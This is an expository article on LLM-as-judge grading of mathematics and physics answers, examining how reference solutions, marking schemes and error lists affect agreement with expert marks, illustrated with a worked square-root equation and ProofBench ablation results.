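# Reference solutions and known error patterns as context for grading by language models

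## What a judge can be shown, and how its marks are checked

Automated marking of mathematics and physics is older than large language models. Earlier systems relied on hand-written rules, or on statistical models that needed many marked answers to the same kind of question, and they generally failed on new questions and long derivations. A language model can read a full written solution to an unfamiliar question and mark it, and researchers call a model in this role a judge. Universities and olympiad organisers have tried judges on students' scripts, and AI developers use them on the work of other models to measure progress and to supply a reward signal during training.

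A judge needs at least the problem and the student's answer. Marking from these two alone is called blind grading. Whoever sets up the judge can add an answer key (the correct final answer without the working) or a reference solution (a correct solution with all its steps). They can also add a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses marks on that problem and which many papers call a rubric, and a list of known error patterns, which are the mistakes a teacher expects. Examiners have long worked from such documents, but their effect on a language model is less predictable, because a document that helps the judge catch one student's mistake can also lead it to mark down another student whose work is correct but looks unfamiliar.

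### Why matching the final answer is not enough

The simplest way to mark is to have a program compare the final answer with a stored one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this fails for proofs. Many proof problems have no final answer. One from the 2025 US olympiad, for example, asks contestants to show that certain digits all exceed a given number. Where a final answer does exist, the reasoning behind it can still be badly wrong. Experts catch such errors, but they are slow and expensive. Formal proof checkers such as Lean offer certainty, but someone must first translate the proof into a formal language, a step that Ma and colleagues considered brittle at the time.

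Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, counted how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning. They had three frontier models write step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and then looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions. Of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, about one in six. The researchers planted none of these errors. They counted any false claim as an error, even one made while exploring an idea the model later dropped.

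A final answer also doesn't show how much partial credit a student's work deserves. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) studied Indian physics olympiad papers and a university examination in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, where question parts that earned partial credit carried 40% of the available points. A program that only matched final answers would have had to give those parts full marks or zero.

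### One equation and three answers

In a 4-mark question, students solve √(x+6) = x. The usual method is to square both sides to get x² − x − 6 = 0, factorise this as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, and find the roots 3 and −2. Squaring can introduce false roots, so students test both in the original equation. The root 3 works because √9 = 3, but −2 fails because √4 is 2, not −2. The mark scheme gives one mark each for squaring, for finding both roots, for rejecting −2 with a reason, and for stating x = 3.

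Three students answer it:

- Ana squares the equation, rewrites it as x(x − 1) = 6 = 3 × 2, and concludes "so x = 3".
- Ben follows the usual solution as far as the two roots and gives both as his answer.
- Cleo never squares anything. She notes that x equals a square root and so cannot be negative, that x − √(x+6) increases for x at or above 0, and that it equals zero at x = 3. So 3 is the only root.

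Ana's last step is invalid. The product (−2) × (−3) is also 6, so x = −2 also satisfies her equation, and she gives no reason to exclude it. Cleo's argument is complete because the slope of x − √(x+6) is 1 − 1/(2√(x+6)), which stays above 0.79 for every x in her range. A careful expert with the 4-mark scheme might give Ana 1, Ben 2 and Cleo 4.

### Keys and reference solutions

A blind judge has to find the solution itself, or at least check every line without help. Any current model can do that for this equation. But Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that the judge of an olympiad proof must both derive a correct solution and grade the attempt against it. Sometimes a judge has to mark blind because no solution is available. Durham University does not release solutions to its physics examinations, so in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly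 task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had to have 771 examination questions marked blind.

A blind prompt usually contains some general guidance. Ma and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 7 on which a largely correct proof with only minor issues gets 5–6, and partial progress with significant logical errors gets 3–4. The judge must still decide whether Ana's missing root is a minor issue or a significant error.

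The answer key, x = 3, makes Ben's mistake obvious because he gives a value that the key excludes. It also helps Cleo, because her result matches the key and an uncertain judge has less reason to doubt her method. But Ana's final line is right, so a judge that relies on the key will pass her. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues found this pattern in their physics solutions. They gave eight judges the correct answer and warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Compared with blind grading, the share of flawed solutions that the judges flagged rose by 0.30 where the final answer was wrong. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning, the share changed by −0.08 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.03), so there was no sign that the key helped. With so few solutions, the study could have missed a small benefit, but not one close to 0.30.

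Answer keys can be wrong. The same team examined 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical official answers.

Scoring the final result and the derivation separately can stop the key from dominating the grade. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level physics problems, has a strict answer score, which accepts only a result equivalent to the reference, and a process score, which rates each derivation step at 1, 0.5 or 0. Ana would get full marks for the answer but lose marks for the derivation.

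A reference solution gives the judge something to compare each step with. It includes a second root, −2, that Ana never mentions, and the judge can then easily see that −2 also satisfies x(x − 1) = 6. It also shows what Ben left out, because it tests both roots and he tests neither. But none of Cleo's steps appear in it, so the judge might mark her down for taking a different approach. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues tell their judge that the reference is "not necessarily the only valid solution", although if it contains a final answer, that answer is the only one to accept. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), which compares a judge with human teaching assistants, reports that the judge sometimes compared a student's work directly with the instructor's solution and gave a lower grade because the approach differed significantly.

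### Marking schemes and lists of errors

Most marking schemes are built from checkpoints, which are intermediate steps with marks of their own. Applied literally, the four checkpoints for √(x+6) = x give Ana 2 marks, for squaring and for stating x = 3. Ben also gets 2, and Cleo gets 1, for her last line. The scheme shows which steps Ana skipped, but it still ranks her above Cleo, the only one of the three with a correct solution.

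Examination boards have rules for cases like Ana's. In Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance* for A-level mathematics, an M mark rewards a method, an A mark for accuracy counts only if the candidate has earned the related M mark, and a B mark doesn't depend on other marks. The tag "cso", for "correct solution only", withholds a mark if that part of the question contains any error. Ana keeps her 2 if the last checkpoint is a B mark, but drops to 1 if it has a cso tag.

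Other schemes would mark the same work differently. The New York State Education Department's *Algebra II Rating Guide* (2026) covers a very similar question, also worth 4 credits and with one false root. Students who do the work but fail to reject the false root get 3 credits, so Ben would get a higher mark under this scheme. The right value with no work gets 1. A correct response from "an obviously incorrect procedure" gets 0, and a strict teacher might give Ana that mark. All these marks are defensible, so a judge's mark is right or wrong only relative to a particular scheme, and a judge without the scheme can disagree with the expert without making a mathematical mistake.

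For olympiad proofs, Ma and colleagues had a language model write the schemes, each in three parts: checkpoints that add up to 7 points, with at least 4 for the main idea; a list of arguments that earn no points; and a list of deductions, of which the judge applies only the largest. Their scheme for a problem about the roots of a polynomial gives 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for four steps, caps a proof that stops after the second step at 3 points, and gives no credit for specific examples alone. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) merges the scheme with the reference solution by putting running totals beside the lines, so "3 points" next to a line means that everything up to there is correct. This suits an answer like Ben's, which follows the reference and then stops, but Cleo's answer has no natural place in it.

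*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that small flaws in the wording of marking schemes often misled the judges and were a major source of their disagreement with human markers. Checkpoints can also reward work that the question did not ask for. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives an example from the International Physics Olympiad, where the scheme set aside 0.1 points each for the behaviour of a quantity v_c(r) at very small and very large r. All five of the agent's solutions derived v_c(r) correctly for every r, but some did not work out the two limits. The authors deducted nothing, because the question had not asked for the limits. They admit that the criterion is "a bit subjective", and they were marking their own system.

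A list of known error patterns describes what students get wrong. The Virginia Department of Education's *Just in Time Quick Check Teachers Notes* (2020) identify failure to check solutions as a common error in equations with square roots, and suggest that some students do not know that a false root can arise. Ben made this mistake. An entry for it might give the judge both the error to look for and the marks to withhold, as in "keeps −2: withhold the marks for rejecting it and for the final answer".

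The list helps in Ana's case only if someone foresaw her particular step, and nobody foresees every bad step. The Virginia notes contain another bad step that a key would partly hide. A fictional student solves √(2x² + 1) = 1 − x by squaring the right-hand side as 1 − x², and gets x = 0. That value satisfies the equation, but the bad step loses the other root, x = −2.

The entry that catches Ben's error can also lead the judge to penalize Cleo wrongly. She does not test for false roots because her method never produces any, but a judge looking for that test will see that it is missing. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues instruct their judge to deduct marks only when the fault actually occurs in the solver's approach, and not for omitting a step that the approach does not need.

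### Unexpected routes, carried errors and the form of the reply

An alternative solution is a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference, and Cleo's mark depends on the rule for handling it. Under the flexible prompt of Ma and colleagues, the judge matches each step to the checkpoint that plays the same logical role. Her remark that x cannot be negative then counts as rejecting −2, and her increasing function replaces the squaring and the search for roots, so she gets all 4 marks. Their strict prompt requires the judge to follow the scheme, and could leave her with 1. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues use a single line, which allows credit for an alternative method "if it is clearly correct". That wording requires the student to make the method's correctness clear, and a judge that cannot follow an unusual argument may withhold marks because of it.

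Human markers work under similar rules. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, told its expert markers to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its method. New York credits correct alternative methods, but if the question prescribes a method, a correct solution by another method gets half credit. Cleo could have received a score of 2 if the question had required algebra.

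A fourth student, Dan, makes an error that carries forward. He squares correctly but factorises x² − x − 6 wrongly as (x − 2)(x + 3), which gives the roots 2 and −3. He rejects −3 because x cannot be negative, and answers x = 2. Under the rule of error carried forward, later steps can earn marks if they follow correctly from an earlier mistake, so Dan loses the mark for the roots and keeps the other 3. AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2023), from another English examination board, marks such steps "ft", short for "follow through from previous incorrect result". It also has a code for "correct answer only". If that code applied to the last checkpoint, Dan would get 2 marks.

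A related rule forbids deducting marks twice for the same mistake. New York applies it to repeated conceptual errors within a response, and Pathak and colleagues put it in their prompt for the olympiad papers. Applying either rule still requires judgement. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes an answer on electromagnetism with an incorrect substitution. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, called it a minor numerical error, carried it forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1, judging that the substitution invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration that the student calculated from it.

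The last part of the prompt specifies the form of the reply. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues ask for only a whole number. Ma and colleagues ask for a score, an assessment that shows how the points add up, and a list of errors. *RealMath-Eval* asks for the location of the first error. In their second round of marking, Pathak and colleagues ask for the location of the evidence behind each credit and a flag on marks that a human should review. If the judge returns only a "2" for Ana, a reader can't tell whether it sawthe invalid step or merely noticed that some lines were missing. The format may also affect the mark itself. In a pilot, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues found that asking one model to write out its reasoning first could reduce its error, but they used bare numbers in the main study to keep the models comparable.

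### Comparing a judge's marks with an expert's

Researchers test a judge by comparing its marks with the grades that human experts gave the same answers. Here yᵢ is the expert grade for answer i, ŷᵢ is the judge's mark for that answer, and n is the number of answers.

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap: (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|.
- Bias keeps the sign: (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ). A positive value means over-marking.
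- The share within one point is the fraction of answers for which |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ 1.
- Rank correlation compares only the order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between an answer's rank with the expert and its rank with the judge. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- Cohen's kappa is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of exact agreement and pₑ the share that chance alone would produce, given how often each marker uses each mark.
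- Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ. Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers with expert grade i and judge's mark j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number to expect by chance. The weight is wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)² for N possible marks, so a gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Giving every disagreement the same weight of 1 turns this back into Cohen's kappa.

The table below has invented marks for the four students and for Eve, who only copies out the equation. The "lookalike" judge rewards resemblance to the reference solution, the "harsh" judge takes one mark off everyone who has at least one, and the "flat" judge gives everyone 2.

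| | Expert | Lookalike | Harsh | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleo | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bias | | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Share within one point | | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Spearman's ρ | | 0.10 | 0.97 | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |

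The lookalike judge has zero bias only because it over-marks Ana by 3 and under-marks Cleo by 3. Like the expert, it uses each mark from 0 to 4 exactly once, so its average and spread match the expert's even though the order is wrong. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues give a similar example with five essays whose true marks are 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who returns these marks in reverse order reproduces their mean and variance but has a rank correlation of −1. Something similar happened in their study when they showed judges sample essays with marks attached. The mean absolute error of the judges' averaged mark fell to 3.2 out of 100, while agreement on the order of the essays stayed near zero.

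The lookalike and flat judges have identical bias, mean absolute error and share within one point. A paper that reported only these measures could not distinguish a judge that gets two students badly wrong from one that never read the answers. The two kappas rank the lookalike and harsh judges in opposite orders. Cohen's kappa is much higher for the lookalike judge, which matches the expert exactly on three answers, while the harsh judge matches on one. Quadratic weighted kappa is higher for the harsh judge. The lookalike judge's squared gaps add up to 18, against 20 by chance, which gives 1 − 18/20 = 0.10. The harsh judge's add up to only 4. Most users would prefer the harsh judge, since adding one mark to every script would make all its marks match the expert's except Eve's 0. But the harsh judge takes a mark from four of the five students and still exceeds 0.70, the quadratic weighted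 kappa that Ospanov and colleagues cite as acceptable for automated scoring in education.

If a study calculates one rank correlation across many problems, a judge can do well simply by giving low marks on hard problems. Ma and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation within each problem and then average the results. They use Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is the number of pairs of answers that the judge and expert put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the lookalike judge, τ is exactly 0. A one-mark error is more serious on a question worth 2 marks than on one worth 20, so Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues divide the error by the marks available.

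A judge that only passes or fails answers has two basic error rates, false acceptance (the share of wrong answers it passes) and false rejection (the share of correct answers it fails). A judge that only matches Ana's last line with the key adds to false acceptance. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus the average of these two rates, so guessing scores 0.5. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained any reasoning error, regardless of its final result.

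### Reliability, validity and the expert grade

A judge is reliable if it gives the same work the same mark each time, and valid if the mark is right. If a judge wrongly gives Ana a 4 on every run, it is reliable but not valid, and averaging repeated runs will not correct the mark.

Validity also depends on what the marks are for. In the final selection camp for India's physics olympiad team, Pathak and colleagues found that the judge's top five students matched the official top five, but in a different order. The judge's marks are good enough for picking the team, but not for awarding a prize to the best student.

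In practice, a judge's mark counts as right if it is close to an expert's, but experts differ. Ma and colleagues had two or more experts mark 41% of the solutions in their ProofBench dataset, and the experts came within one point of each other on a 0 to 7 scale in 87.5% of cases. For the 48 olympiad solutions of Ospanov and colleagues, two experts gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76 and a mean absolute difference of 0.62 points. A judge whose marks differ from one expert's by about 0.6 points on average therefore agrees with that expert about as well as a second expert would, and comparing it with that expert alone cannot show whether the gap comes from the judge's errors.

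Agreement among humans is therefore the baseline for any judge's results. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of their grades for solution quality, while the graduate assistants agreed with the judge on 67%. Ordinary human disagreement does not explain a gap that large. Humans agree less on finer questions, which makes them a weaker standard. In a pilot by Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. When a judge points to the wrong line, it helps to know how many physicists would have chosen the same one.

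The extreme case of disagreement between markers is the physics essays that Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues studied. Five experienced markers read the same scripts, and the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.054, barely distinguishable from random order. Averaging their marks helps only a little. If the markers' errors are independent, even a judge that ranked the scripts perfectly by true quality would correlate at just under 0.5 with the average human mark.

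## Experiments that take the reference solution or marking scheme away

The most direct way to learn what a reference solution or marking scheme adds is to have the same judge mark the same answers with and without it. Ma and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind on ProofBench, their collection of 435 proofs. Several later studies reuse their data or prompts.

### The ProofBench experiment

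The 145 problems in ProofBench come from six competitions between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 36 are from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, and the rest are from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four other contests for school students. Three models that were strong in mid-2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions. Experts with Putnam or national olympiad experience then graded the proofs from 0 to 7 with access to those schemes. Most of the proofs were poor, with a mean grade of 2.38 and a median of 1, according to a poster by Ma and colleagues.

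Six judges then marked every proof under four conditions. They saw only the problem and the proof, or also the reference solution, or the marking scheme, or both documents. These are the results for o3, the best judge overall:

| Shown to o3 | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Bias | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.680 | 49.5% | +0.924 | 0.435 |
| Reference solution | 1.330 | 65.3% | +0.478 | 0.481 |
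| Marking scheme | 1.069 | 72.8% | −0.381 | 0.477 |
| Both | 0.964 | 76.5% | −0.008 | 0.502 |

With both the reference solution and the marking scheme, o3's average error is 43% lower than with neither. The gain from adding the solution to the scheme is the least certain, because the 95% intervals (±0.14 and ±0.12) overlap a good deal. Agreement on the order of the proofs (τ) improves much less than the error does. So the documents mainly helped o3 set the level of its marks and helped it less to rank the proofs, though τ is a coarse measure with only three proofs per problem.

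The other five judges had these mean absolute errors:

| Judge | Problem and proof only | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

The reference solution alone lowers DeepSeek-R1's error by only about 0.1, while the marking scheme cuts it by more than half. Since the mean expert grade is 2.38, a program that gave every proof 0 would have a mean absolute error of 2.38. Even with the reference solution, DeepSeek-R1 does worse than that program, and GPT-4o only matches it. A reference solution shows what a complete proof looks like but not how many points an incomplete one deserves, and these two models apparently could not infer that.

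Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge matters far more than the context, and the context far more than the instructions. Their results only partly support the first claim. DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme (1.298) is more accurate than o3 or GPT-5 without one (1.680 and 1.708), so on this task a good scheme can make up for a considerably weaker judge.

### Strict and flexible instructions

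Gemini 2.5 Pro grades better with the marking scheme alone (1.142) than with both the scheme and the reference solution (1.342). The same is true of every other judge in the second table and of two open models that Ma and colleagues tested separately. Adding the reference solution therefore appears to make grading worse when the judge already has a scheme.

But the prompts for the two conditions also differ in their wording. The scheme-only prompt is strict, whereas the prompt with both documents is the flexible one that credits other valid methods. For three of the judges, Ma and colleagues also tried a strict prompt with both documents, which allows a fairer comparison:

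| Judge | Both, flexible | Both, strict | Scheme only, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | 1.069 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | 1.234 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | 1.142 |

When the instructions are strict in both conditions, adding the reference solution raises the error by about 0.03 for o3 and o4-mini and by 0.09 for Gemini. These differences are smaller than the margins of error. More than half of Gemini's apparent loss is therefore associated with the wording of the prompt, and the reference solution seems to add very little for a judge that already has a marking scheme written from it. No condition combines the flexible wording with the scheme alone, so it is unknown whether o3's better result with both documents comes from the reference or from the flexible wording.

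Ma and colleagues attribute the pattern to ability, arguing that a strong judge can match an unfamiliar argument to the right checkpoints, while a middling judge needs firmer rules. The judges' original bias is a simpler explanation for much of it. Strict wording lowered the average mark of all three judges by a similar amount, between 0.30 and 0.37. Gemini and o4-mini had been over-marking by 0.63 and 0.76, so lower marks brought them closer to the experts, whereas o3 had almost no bias to correct and became too harsh. Strict wording also reduced Kendall's τ for all three, which is evidence against the idea that it made the middling judges more discerning.

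For a small judge, however, strict wording may do more than lower the marks. For *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) needed an inexpensive judge to train a proof-writing model, and tested candidate prompts on 438 solutions that humans had graded. They measured error after subtracting each judge's average mark on a problem from its marks on that problem, so being uniformly harsher could not improve a judge's result. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B still had a lower error with a strict version of the ProofBench prompt (1.21) than with the flexible one (1.43). The two strict prompts are not identical. The one that Qu and colleagues print includes an instruction to penalise omitted steps automatically, but it also keeps a passage about crediting other methods.

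They also tested adding the reference solution to the marking scheme. This made three small judges slightly worse (1.26 instead of 1.19 for the judge they chose), and they left it out. The test compared the judges' marks with Gemini 3 Pro's rather than with human grades, so it is weaker evidence than ProofBench, but its result agrees with the comparison under strict instructions.

These averages don't show which students strict grading harms. A strict prompt could reduce the average error by making the model correctly mark down many weak proofs, yet still lead it to fail a student like Cleo, who solved √(x+6) = x by an unexpected route.

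### Why a blind judge over-marks weak proofs

Ma and colleagues propose that a blind judge struggles because it doesn't know how far a proof has got. Their problem about the roots of a polynomial shows how this could happen. The polynomial has distinct roots, and all its divisors of a certain degree have at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that it has a nonreal root. The reference solution takes four steps:

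1. It reduces the problem to a simpler case.
2. It uses the pigeonhole principle to find two divisors with a zero coefficient in the same position.
3. It deduces that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row.
4. It proves that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots.

Suppose a student completes the first two steps correctly and then writes that the result follows. A judge with the scheme can identify that the last two steps are missing and that the proof can earn at most 3 points. A judge without the scheme has to work out steps 3 and 4 itself before it can identify the omission. If it can't, it is likely to give too many marks, because the algebra is correct and the ending is confident. A judge that can't work out what a complete proof requires may also take marks off a good one for a gap that isn't there.

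The marks fit this account. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 gave a higher mark than it did with both in over 60% of cases. Its marks without them were too high by an average of 1.7 points on proofs that the experts had graded 0 to 2. On proofs graded 5 to 7, they were on average 0.8 points lower than the marks it gave with both documents. Ma and colleagues also looked at proofs by two small models. About 70% of these proofs earned 0, and the average proof deserved less than 1 point. DeepSeek-R1's marks for them were off by an average of 3.65 points without the two documents and 0.75 with them.

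They then inspected the 20 proofs on which the blind and informed versions of o3 disagreed most, by at least 4 points. In 80% of these, a sophisticated presentation hid a basic logical error. One proof of a 2022 Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails when certain numbers exceed 1 in absolute value. The informed judge found the error and gave 1 point, while the blind judge called the proof "essentially correct" and gave 7. The share of proofs with such hidden errors would probably be lower among smaller disagreements.

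It is less clear that the blind judge goes wrong *because* it cannot solve the problem. As evidence that it does, Ma and colleagues split the problems by o3's score when it wrote the proof itself. Where o3 had scored 2 or less, blind o3 over-marked by 1.4 points. Where it had scored 5 or more, the informed judge gave the higher marks, by 0.9. But most proofs for problems that o3 cannot solve are weak, including o3's own, so over-marking of weak proofs would produce this split whatever its cause. Any judge that gives marks nearer the middle of the scale when unsure will also over-mark weak proofs and under-mark strong ones. A better test would compare proofs with the same expert grade on problems that the judge can and cannot solve.

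Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe two more specific ways in which blind judges pass bad proofs. In one, the judge repeats the faulty step in its own reasoning and accepts it. In the other, it finds a gap, supplies the missing argument and credits the student with it. Their first example is an invalid combination of inequalities, which a judge could catch without knowing the rest of the solution. Some over-marking is therefore a failure to check what the student wrote, and a reference solution may not fix it.

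### Sharing a marking scheme with the experts

The experts in ProofBench graded with the same model-written schemes that the judges received. This complicates the main result, because schemes can assign different marks to the same work, as they did for √(x+6) = x. If the scheme gives 3 points for half a proof, a judge that has read the scheme will match the expert, while a judge without the scheme has to guess how many points the expert gave.

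Experts who reviewed early versions of these schemes complained that many gave marks for merely stating a lemma, and that they usually rewarded steps along the official solution. For one problem, the competition's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved, while the model's scheme gave it for reaching particular steps of the official proof. In response, Ma and colleagues revised the prompt and told the experts to treat the scheme as a detailed reference and not as a rigid checklist. These changes reduce the weaknesses but do not remove them. The experts could also consult an AI judgement of each proof, which may have drawn some of their grades towards those of an AI judge.

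Ma and colleagues gauged how much the marking scheme matters by changing the schemes they gave o3 while keeping the expert grades and reference solutions the same. Gemini wrote one replacement set with the original prompt, and o3 wrote another.

| Shown to o3 | Mean absolute error | Bias | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and original scheme | 0.964 | −0.008 | 0.502 |
| Reference and new Gemini scheme | 1.156 | +0.219 | 0.515 |
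| Reference and o3's scheme | 1.196 | +0.020 | 0.460 |
| Reference only | 1.330 | +0.478 | 0.481 |

The replacement schemes preserve about 70% of the original scheme's improvement over blind grading, which has an error of 1.680. However, the original scheme lowers the error by 0.366 compared with the reference solution alone, while the replacements lower it by only 0.174 and 0.134. More than half of the scheme's apparent benefit over the reference solution therefore depended on having the experts' own scheme.

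Some of the loss may be due to the quality of the replacement schemes. Ma and colleagues report in their poster that experts had verified the original schemes, but they don't mention anyone checking the replacements. The rankings of the proofs suggest that quality is not the only cause. With the new Gemini schemes, o3 ranked the proofs about as well as before (0.515 against 0.502) but gave higher marks, as would be expected if the old and new schemes reward the same steps but allot different marks to them. With the schemes that o3 wrote, however, the ranking did get worse.

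The test may also understate the problem, because both replacements came from the same prompt and reference solutions as the originals and so probably share some features with them. A teacher could independently write a good scheme that agrees less well with the ProofBench experts.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. An examination board wants the judge to apply its scheme, including its conventions, so agreement with the scheme is a success. Someone who wants to know whether a scheme helps a judge understand proofs should discount the figure of 0.964.

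### Context compared with reasoning format

In ProofBench, changing how the judge works but not its documents had much smaller effects. Ma and colleagues gave o3 both documents and ran it five times on every proof. Taking the median of the five marks reduced the average error from 0.981 for a single run to 0.926. Averaging the five marks ranked the proofs best (τ of 0.578, against 0.509 for a single run), but it lowered the share of marks within one point of the expert's from about 75% to 70%. An average is rarely a whole number, and a mark of 4.2 is more than one point away from an expert's 3, while a mark of 4 is not.

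Splitting the work into stages did not help o3, the best judge. In one version, the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that list to choose a mark. This raised o3's error from 0.964 to 1.065 and lowered o4-mini's from 1.367 to 1.245. In another version, the judge criticised its own first assessment before giving a final verdict, which changed the error by about 0.05 or less. These changes are small compared with the gap of 0.55 to 1.5 points between blind grading and grading with both documents.

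*Rethinking LLM Judges* (ICLR 2026) examined reasoning format more directly on two sets of human-graded competition solutions. Letting the judge reason freely before marking often made its marks less consistent, and had no significant effect on performance. Prescribing a structure for the reasoning often improved agreement with the human grades. Three popular multi-step methods, including a debate between models, did worse than simpler ones. The most dependable strategy was a single prompt that told the judge to compare the student's solution explicitly with a reference answer. It was among the top three for all five judges and the best for three of them.

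This is a ranking of strategies, so it can't be converted into points on the ProofBench scale. It does suggest that a judge given a reference may not compare the two solutions unless the prompt tells it to. The ProofBench prompt for the reference-only condition asked for a comparison only "where relevant", which might be one reason DeepSeek-R1 benefited so little from the reference.

*Mixture of Graders* tested 13 strategies on the same two sets and also found that explicit comparison was the best single choice on average. At least one other strategy did better on 76% of problems, but this is weak evidence that different problems suit different strategies. If all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck, some other strategy would beat explicit comparison on about 92% of problems. Better evidence is that a small model, trained to choose a strategy for each problem, reduced the mean squared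 error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

Simple additions also beat elaborate procedures in tests of automated grading by RAND, an American research institute. A single rubric lowered the normalised mean absolute error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than complex pipelines did, and breaking the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. *RefGrader* favours grading in several steps, but uses them to build a marking scheme from reference solutions. It adopted this approach after finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when grading in one step, reliably flags wrong solutions but struggles with partial credit.

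### Errors that remain with both documents

The best configuration in Ma and colleagues' study, ProofGrader, combines several runs of o3 given the reference solution, the marking scheme and flexible instructions. Its grades are still more than a point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than a point too low in 12.2%. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of five runs differed from the expert grade by 2 points or more.

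The over-marked proofs often resembled the marking scheme. One had the expected sections and lemmas and several correct manipulations, but falsely claimed that a whole range of number pairs met a condition. Another relied on the false claim that an expression is never negative. The judge treated this as a missing justification, although it invalidated the entire method. A third built an elaborate argument from paths and heights but never checked that the paths do not cross. The scheme's checkpoints describe what a good proof contains, but a bad proof can contain similar statements.

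Under-marking often came from reading the proof too literally. One solution began with incorrect equations, then started again and reached a complete, valid proof. A human would grade the final argument, but ProofGrader deducted marks for the false start. Elsewhere a single mistake was penalised twice, once through the several checkpoints it caused to fail and again through a deduction for a major error. In a geometry proof with a sound method, one mislabelled point led the judge to treat every later claim about angles and lines as unproven.

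In a separate comparison, all three judges made their largest errors on proofs by their own model. On average, Gemini over-marked its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and under-marked o3's by 0.09, so its own proofs account for much of its weak result with both documents. DeepSeek-R1 also over-marked itself. The o3 judge was harsher on its own proofs than on the others, so simple favouritism does not explain all three results.

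A judge with these faults can still be useful for choosing among proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts graded all 464. A perfect selector's picks would have had an average grade of 4.62. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14, and those of a simple judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the simple judge and a perfect selector.

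This comparison changes several things at once, because ProofGrader has a finer scale, more context and repeated runs. The scale alone matters a great deal. Judges that gave only a pass-or-fail verdict did much worse than judges that graded from 0 to 7, since a verdict cannot separate two proofs that both pass or both fail. In the poster's example, the experts and the judge with the finer scale both gave an IMO proof a 6, while the other judge rejected it over one incorrect inequality and a false side claim. Context also mattered. Among single-run judges with the finer scale, the one with both the reference solution and the marking scheme chose best, followed by the one with only the reference solution and then the one with neither. The experts also used marking schemes for these grades, so the worry about a shared scheme applies here too.

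### Newer judges and correct-or-incorrect verdicts

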